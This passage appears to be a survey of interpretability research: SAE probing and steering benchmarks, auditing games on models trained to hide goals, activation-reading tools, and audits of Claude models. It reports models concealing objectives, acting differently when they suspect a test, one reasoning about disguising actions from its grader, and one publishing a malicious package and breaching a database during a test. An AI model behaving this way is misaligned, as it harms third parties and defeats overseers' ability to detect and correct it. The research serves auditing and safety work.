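Some results are more favourable to SAEs. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and it often disagreed with the labels. Many of the labels were wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on sentences where the vote contradicted the label. This makes sense, because the SAE had learned the feature without seeing those labels.

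The main comparison may also slightly favour the ordinary methods because it used layer 20, where they worked best. If an SAE has one clean feature for a concept at some other layer, a sparse probe at layer 20 would miss it, while a dense probe could still combine many weak clues. However, this seems unlikely to explain results across so many datasets.

The most worrying finding for the research programme may be the lack of clear progress between SAE designs. The paper compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when researchers were working hard to rebuild activations more accurately. The newer designs made slightly better probes, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

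### Steering with features and with prompts

Golden Gate Claude had suggested that SAEs might also be useful for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English.

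The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so any low rating pulls it down sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction scores zero. This scoring method matters because steering strongly along a vector tends to damage the rest of the answer.

The benchmark has a second part, in which each method has to detect whether a text contains the concept. These are average scores for some of the methods:

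| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

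Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering. SAEs did worse than a steering vector made by subtracting one average from another, which needs only a small set of examples. The linear probe, which had clearly beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, was even worse than SAEs at steering, which shows that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for changing behaviour.

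The two SAE rows differ in how the researchers chose the feature for each concept. In the first, they relied on automatic descriptions. In the second, they used labelled examples to find the best match, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The poor detection score in the first row was therefore mostly due to picking the wrong features. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic descriptions tend to be about individual words and miss broader ideas.

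Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*. Some features are active when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. Others affect the output and steer much better. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, and found that features with high input scores were relatively ineffective for steering even when they looked relevant to the concept.

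Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, improved on this by choosing features according to how much turning up each one changes the model's confidence in its next word. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without any selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new method. The last figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. It is still less than half the score for prompting on the same model in AxBench, although the concepts were different.

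The most favourable result so far is in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which Jørgensen and Hansen call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still worked better, which they think is hard to avoid because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

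The two results are not fully comparable, because AxBench tested every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags and features that matched best. Common tags are also probably easier concepts. But together with the earlier work on selection, the comparison is good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAEs. How best to select features remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice.

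### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang and colleagues also asked whether SAEs that people find easier to understand work better, as much SAE research had more or less assumed. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an interpretability score and a steering score.

They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares the SAEs in pairs. A pair agrees if the more interpretable SAE also steers better:

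τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The value of τ is 1 if every pair agrees and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found a τ of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent among those with many active features.

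Repeating the analysis with only the best steering features from each SAE lowered τ to 0.08, or agreement on about 54% of pairs, which could easily be chance. So interpretability helps a little if someone picks features blindly, but apparently not if they pick them for their effects.

The result depends on how the study measured interpretability. It used an automated score similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues used, and a feature that responds to a single word can score well even if it reveals very little about how the model works. The study is good evidence against choosing SAEs by this score, but much weaker evidence that understanding a model does not help people control it.

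### Locating causes inside a model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a method correctly locates the parts of a model that cause its behaviour. This is closer to the original aims of mechanistic interpretability than the tests above, which all measure usefulness. The benchmark's four tasks include arithmetic and school science questions.

The first half of the benchmark is about circuits. The researchers keep a proposed circuit as it is and replace everything outside it with activations from a different input. They then calculate

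f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and "nothing" means that they have replaced every part. If f is 1, the circuit alone behaves like the full model. A large enough circuit always reaches 1, so the benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and reports the average distance from 1.

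Random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.75, where 0 is perfect. The best method overall estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, which developers also use in training. It scored 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.22 on the harder science questions. This is a clear success for interpretability, but it shows only that researchers can find the important parts of a model, not that they understand what those parts do.

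The second half tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

SAE features were no better at this than the model's ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions specifically to pass this kind of test. Even so, at its best layer it produced the expected answer only 65% of the time for the carried digit in Llama 3.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition based on the benchmark found better circuits by combining several methods, and located variables much better with non-linear methods.

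MIB tests whether SAEs can identify the variables that a model uses, which was the main reason for training them. This makes it important for interpreting the other results, because it can't be dismissed as a test of something SAEs were never meant to do. MIB also shows that other interpretability methods were making measurable progress while SAEs were struggling.

### Marks's objection to the tasks

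Marks, who had himself called for practical tests, thought DeepMind had picked a bad one. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That might be true, in his view, but the arguments for it were fairly weak, and it was not really a claim about SAEs.

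He did not mean this as a defence of interpretability. He wrote that if an obvious method that doesn't involve interpretability beats an SAE, people should conclude that they need interpretability less than they thought. He put DeepMind's result in this group because the dense probe served only as a classifier. He was disappointed that researchers kept choosing applications where interpretability had no realistic chance of an advantage.

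Marks thought a fairer test would let someone read the descriptions of the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this, with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked the eight features a probe used by relevance to the task, and the researchers then removed the least relevant. On two of the three datasets, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar text, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC when the probes moved to unfamiliar text.

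Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind. Other practical tests had failed too, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second in the probing experiment, but he thought such a large gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts.

Marks seems to be right about the sparse probes. The DeepMind researchers wrote that they were now "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data. But his objection does not apply to their finding that probes did worse on activations rebuilt by an SAE than on the originals, because a perfect SAE would rebuild the activations exactly and the probes would do equally well. Nor does it apply to MIB's result on variables, at least not in the same form. These results are therefore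 stronger evidence against current SAEs than against the idea behind them.

The objection also matters less to people who only want to detect harmful requests. The dense probe works and costs very little, whether or not SAEs ever had a good chance. DeepMind's team was surprised by how well it worked and expected such probes to be useful for cheap monitoring of advanced models.

### Discovering what nobody has labelled

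The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they learn without labels, so they can find concepts nobody was looking for. Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, argued in reply to the DeepMind results that learning without labels is the only way to learn something new. Nanda agreed that finding unknown concepts was still promising, and said that most of the impressive uses of SAEs involved generating hypotheses.

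For example, the DeepMind team is not sure it would ever have noticed the question marks in its data with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that an SAE feature active on punctuation separated the two classes well in the dataset of human and AI writing. This led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

They then checked whether an ordinary probe could have revealed the same thing. They ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had descriptions, but it was not essential. It may have a real advantage when there are several hidden patterns, because it can list many of them separately, while an ordinary probe gives only one direction, which shows the strongest pattern or a mixture.

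A reader of the DeepMind post suggested another possible advantage of SAEs. A model may have its own concept that only roughly matches what people mean by harmful intent, and predicting the model's behaviour requires understanding that concept. A probe trained on human labels is fitted to the human concept, whereas an SAE might find the model's. The reader proposed testing SAEs on predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a better test of understanding than agreement with human labels.

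Marks guessed that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He expected more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect the data to isolate it. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and a model that tells them what they want to hear will give the same answers whenever people are right. A commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice, since researchers willing to put great effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data instead. The experiments so far don't settle this, because in nearly all of them the researchers had the data to isolate what they were looking for.

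Researchers also have not settled whether any tasks require mechanistic methods. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses, groups them by whether they improve models' alignment, capability or efficiency. But a method can be useful in all three areas without being the only one that would work. In late 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues still listed when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also wrote that it was unclear whether current methods could deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

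Experiments that compare interpretability tools with simpler methods are biased against tools meant for discovery. To score a method, researchers need to know the right answer, which usually means having labelled examples, and simple methods can learn from those same labels. The experiments are therefore a reliable guide to what works when people already know what they are looking for. One way to reduce the bias is to train a secret flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

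## Tests on models with deliberately hidden goals

Interpretability researchers can rarely check a claim about what is inside an ordinary model, because they have no known answer to compare it with. Some researchers therefore train a flaw, such as a hidden goal, into a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer. They call the resulting model a model organism, and the search for its flaw an auditing game. A tool counts as useful if it helps investigators find the flaw more often.

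### Anthropic's auditing game

Most later tests follow a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. The first stage used invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

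Anyone might notice a model adding chocolate to an unlikely recipe, but it is harder to find the single goal behind dozens of such habits. Four teams searched for the goal without being told what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their tools included SAEs, whose active features gave them useful clues.

Later work made the SAE's contribution look smaller. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents to repeat the game many times. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data by topic (semantic search).

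Ordinary search also works very well on this model. When Fraser-Taliente's team gave agents the first-stage data, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the second-stage data did worse because they expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that part. Search is a strong baseline for the original game, but it depends on the data containing incriminating documents, which might not exist for a goal that arose by accident.

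### Secrets and opening words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted smaller secrets in models, which made the results easier to score. One group gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed instructions written in a code called Base64 but would not reveal them. A third gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender but denied knowing it. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret, with or without help from a tool.

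The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. They probably worked because the secrecy training had taught the models to refuse questions, and that training is less effective once the answer has begun. The methods did badly on the secret word, although asking for it in another language improved the results.

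Two white-box methods, one using SAE features and the other the logit lens, also helped, but less. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Both methods worked better on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to answer. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, and the secret may then not appear in the activations.

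In an earlier draft of the paper, the white-box methods looked much better on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models almost entirely on data about the secret, which left an unusually strong trace in the activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, most of the advantage disappeared.

### Larger benchmarks

Testing a tool on one model organism gives little evidence of how it will do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour once with documents describing it and once with chat transcripts demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

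An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools were all black-box: continuing raw text (58.0%), writing the user's messages (53.2%) and prefilling (51.6%). A second AI model wrote many varied prompts for each of these tools. Without the second model, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

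White-box tools did much worse, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Average of five white-box tools | Text continuation with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder secrecy training | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger secrecy training | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, milder secrecy training | about 34%, the same as chat alone | modest gain |
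| Transcripts, stronger secrecy training | 3.8 points below chat alone | at most 2.1 points above chat alone |

The comparison puts the white-box tools at some disadvantage. The helper could try many prompts and follow the agent's hints, whereas the SAE, the logit lens and one other tool read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Those prompts might never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

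Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the SAE pointed to AI regulation, and the agent's success at finding a bias against it rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16.

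White-box tools should be most useful when a model's own statements are unhelpful. *Pando* (2026) tests this with models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution stood out. This method estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and others in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

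Results can even differ between similar flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that three white-box methods all helped an auditor find a planted racial bias in medical models, but that steering made it harder to find an age bias.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Researchers have recently tried to avoid the work of interpreting SAE features by training language models to describe activations directly.

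An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take activations from the model they are investigating and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. The prompt also contains a question, such as whether the text is positive or what secret word the model is hiding, and the oracle answers in ordinary language. At each placeholder, the calculation is

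h → h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one under study. The scaling gives both the same length, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some ask about a model's instructions, some ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask the oracle to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from. On Cywiński's models, it identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box tool, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. It achieved these results even though its training included no activations from models with planted secrets.

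A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labelled examples of what activations mean. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

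FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

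The researchers tested the method on the model from the original auditing game, this time without giving the agents any training data to search. Anthropic's separate summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Successful agents typically got the model to show one of its odd habits, then found descriptions that connected the habit to known biases of reward models.

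This is the clearest case in these tests of a white-box tool finding a complex hidden goal that other methods usually missed, but the setup favored the tool. The verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fake study, and some of its description may have come from there instead of from the activation. A correct description is therefore weaker evidence about what the activation contained, though an auditor may not care about the source. The researchers had also chosen a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

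### Whether the descriptions are true

Both tools can produce false claims. Activation oracles often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express doubt. In one test, an autoencoder given a rhyme about a carrot described the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. People can catch mistakes about the text by checking it, but they can't easily check a claim about what the model is planning.

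The descriptions are also hard to trace. An SAE feature or a linear probe is a simple calculation on the activation, so a researcher can see exactly what produced the result. The verbalizer is a whole language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. It might also draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain.

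Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the scoring method cannot solve this problem. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, the second could be false without lowering the score. A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

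One reply is that editing the description of an activation can change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente's team took a description in which Claude seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and changed the word to "mouse". They reconstructed an activation from each version and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the user asked for odd numbers, but the model gave even ones because it had been told in its instructions that they would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often.

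Šekrst and Geld accept that these descriptions pick out something that affects behaviour, but say this doesn't establish what that something is. The second activation might hold a belief about rewards, or only a copy of the instruction. Their point seems right, but the experiments are still much better evidence than reconstruction alone, because a description unconnected to the model's processing should not allow this kind of control.

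The developers also recommend looking for repeated themes instead of trusting single claims, and confirming those themes with other methods. Anthropic follows this advice when it uses autoencoders to audit models before release. Šekrst and Geld object that other methods are least available for the problems that matter most, such as finding a well-hidden goal. Researchers who plant a goal can check the findings against it, but they have no such known answer for a released model.

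In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims. Near the end of training, they had another model reward verifiably true claims and penalize false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss elsewhere. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Long training also made descriptions worse at revealing some useful information, such as the mathematical method a model had used, even though reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that the reconstruction score measures something other than the quality of an explanation.

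A related worry is that these tools may recover the original text from the activations and then comment on that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions added nothing to what the text already gave. Planted secrets are a good safeguard because the secret word never appears in the text. Bazzani and Mossing addressed this worry in another way, by asking the small model Qwen3-8B to judge traits such as a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions for this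 task.

### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

Developers usually plant a goal by briefly training a finished model on one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this can make the goal unrealistically easy to find. They compared the model's activations before and after the extra training, using text unrelated to the goal. Across 33 model organisms of up to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent could usually work out the subject of the training from the difference alone. They recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

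Mixing unrelated data into the training did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

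Other changes to the training had a much larger effect. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers trained directly, but 10.8% of the time in the subset where the quirk was built into a stage of the model's original training. In new models trained to copy the outputs of a model with a quirk, the oracles succeeded only 16.3% of the time. A tool's score on one model organism may therefore depend more on how the model was made than on how good the tool is. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is uncertain.

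Natural behaviour may also differ in kind from behaviour that researchers train into a model deliberately. Adam Karvonen, who led the work on activation oracles, tested this with other researchers in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and tried to find its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

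They then asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. The agent was no more accurate with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE than when it only read the conversation. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Autoencoder descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims about edits that worked.

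Karvonen and colleagues think planted secrets are easier to find because they produce signals that don't fit the conversation. If a model's activations keep pointing to the word "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it, an auditor can guess that the word matters. In the Gemma example, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was knowing which part mattered.

The negative result applies only to tools that read activations, because the study excluded steering and patching, which could have come close to running the edits. The result also doesn't show that the tools would miss a real hidden goal. Like a planted goal, a real one would come from training and might not appear in the prompt. But if the model had acquired it gradually, from many kinds of data, it might not leave the concentrated trace that makes many planted goals easy to find.

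## Uses on real models: audits, monitoring, investigations and science

When interpretability researchers study a model that people use, they have no planted answer to check their findings against. They also rarely have a comparison group, such as a second team investigating the same model without interpretability tools. Most reports come from the companies that built the models, and those companies choose what to publish. A published success therefore shows that a tool can help, but not how often it does. More informative questions are what people decided because of the result and whether they could have learned the same thing by a simpler method.

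### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests new models with honeypots, invented situations in which a model could do something unethical and apparently get away with it. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's confidential techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance period without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of a set of honeypots. When Anthropic tested its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 of them in 2025, the model never misbehaved.

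In more than 80% of its answers, however, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test, and it might have behaved well only for that reason. To investigate this, researchers first compared snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Using an SAE, they found that several features had become more active on tests of misalignment. These included features labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "rationalism and AI safety". Other features had become less active, including one that responded to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters. Anthropic took the decline of that feature as a sign that the model had also genuinely improved.

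The researchers then exaggerated the differences between the old and new models. They used only the scores, called logits, that each model gives to possible next words:

amplified = new + α(new − old)

For example, suppose the new model can either call the situation a test or carry on, and it scores calling it a test 2 points lower. That gives calling it a test a probability of about 12%. If the old model scored it 4 points lower (about 2%), then α = 1 changes the new model's gap from −2 to −2 + (−2 + 4) = 0, and the probability rises to 50%. With this amplification, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier, sometimes in situations where it normally didn't mention them. The method makes rare behaviour easier to see without using activations.

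In the main experiment, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested and steered the model's activations away from each in turn. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and for some of them it also made the model misbehave. In the example above, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

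The effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The often-quoted figure of about 8% from this audit is the highest result from 14 vectors, after the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. Most vectors gave between 1 and 5%, or nothing. The figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test.

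This conclusion could still be wrong if the steering also changed something else. Any strong steering might damage a model's judgement, so the researchers also steered against ten random SAE features. They saw no misbehaviour, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But a vector can still represent more than its label suggests. If one of the steering vectors combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", steering against it would make the model less ethical whether or not it had noticed the test. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features did not seem to be about ethics.

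The results on financial crimes offer some further reassurance. Sonnet 4.5 seldom said it was being tested there, so a vector that only weakened its ethics should have caused misbehaviour, and none occurred. But the financial crimes test may just be easier to pass. The deleted files also leave some doubt, because the model did not discuss the decision at all, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or slightly damaged its reasoning. Researchers could learn more by steering a model trained to act differently when tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained such models.

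Steering shows only what happens when someone interferes with the model. To see whether the features matter in normal use, the researchers took 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot that still misbehaved occasionally. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. So test awareness, at least as these features represent it, explains only a small part of the variation in that snapshot's behaviour.

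SAEs were not clearly necessary for the steering. In a further experiment, another AI model held long conversations with Sonnet 4.5 to look for bad behaviour. Two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of it: the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content, and the difference between the model's activations on the fictional and real prompts, which anyone with access to the activations can compute from two sentences. The SAE was more useful for comparing snapshots, where it pointed to what had changed in training without anyone having to guess.

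Anthropic released the model. Even with steering, it had misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic judged it to be fairly well aligned. The company also concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended audits of this kind before every major release.

The model had said that it suspected a test, which was reason enough to doubt its perfect score without interpretability. Steering gave a rough idea of how much the suspicion mattered. This is hard to learn from text alone, because a tester cannot make a model forget what it has noticed just by asking. Steering also changed some decisions, including the one about the deleted files, where the model's normal answer had not mentioned a test. This suggests that the model can be aware of a test without saying so.

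### Later system cards

The problem grew with stronger models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the 2026 model made a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that it also seemed even more aware of being tested than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also examined what happened inside Mythos Preview when it broke rules. The US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST) summarises the findings in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while the model carried out forbidden actions. This is suggestive, but Segerie's point about the gun feature applies. A model may represent concealment because it is hiding something, or because it has recognised that its situation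 involves hiding things. In these cases, the forbidden actions were also visible without examining the model's internals.

In a more important episode, which occurred during training, the model reasoned internally about disguising its actions from the system that graded it, according to IST. It did not include that reasoning in its scratchpad, so someone who read only the scratchpad would have missed it. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the final model is "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

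### Investigations of real incidents

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Testers had asked each model to find a secret on a target machine and told it that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching the text of transcripts. It eventually scanned about 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

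In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later investigated whether the statements were an honest reading of the evidence.

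Most of the answer came from experiments with text. Anthropic showed each piece of information from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs, as it had without them. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

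Another experiment suggested why the model kept going. It stopped 90% of the time right after a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time once it had taken three more turns.

The researchers also used two white-box tools. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. With this lens, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" showed up at 11.6% of positions while the model was describing its environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. The second tool was a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic found 234 actions in which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, and in 44 of them the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

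The difference in the first result is small. The 44 actions are hard to assess without knowing how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions when a model is actually in a simulation. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description was of a real Stripe payment page having loaded, which could mean that the page worked instead of showing an error message. The Mythos 5 results are consistent with hidden doubts, but they would not be convincing without the experiments on text.

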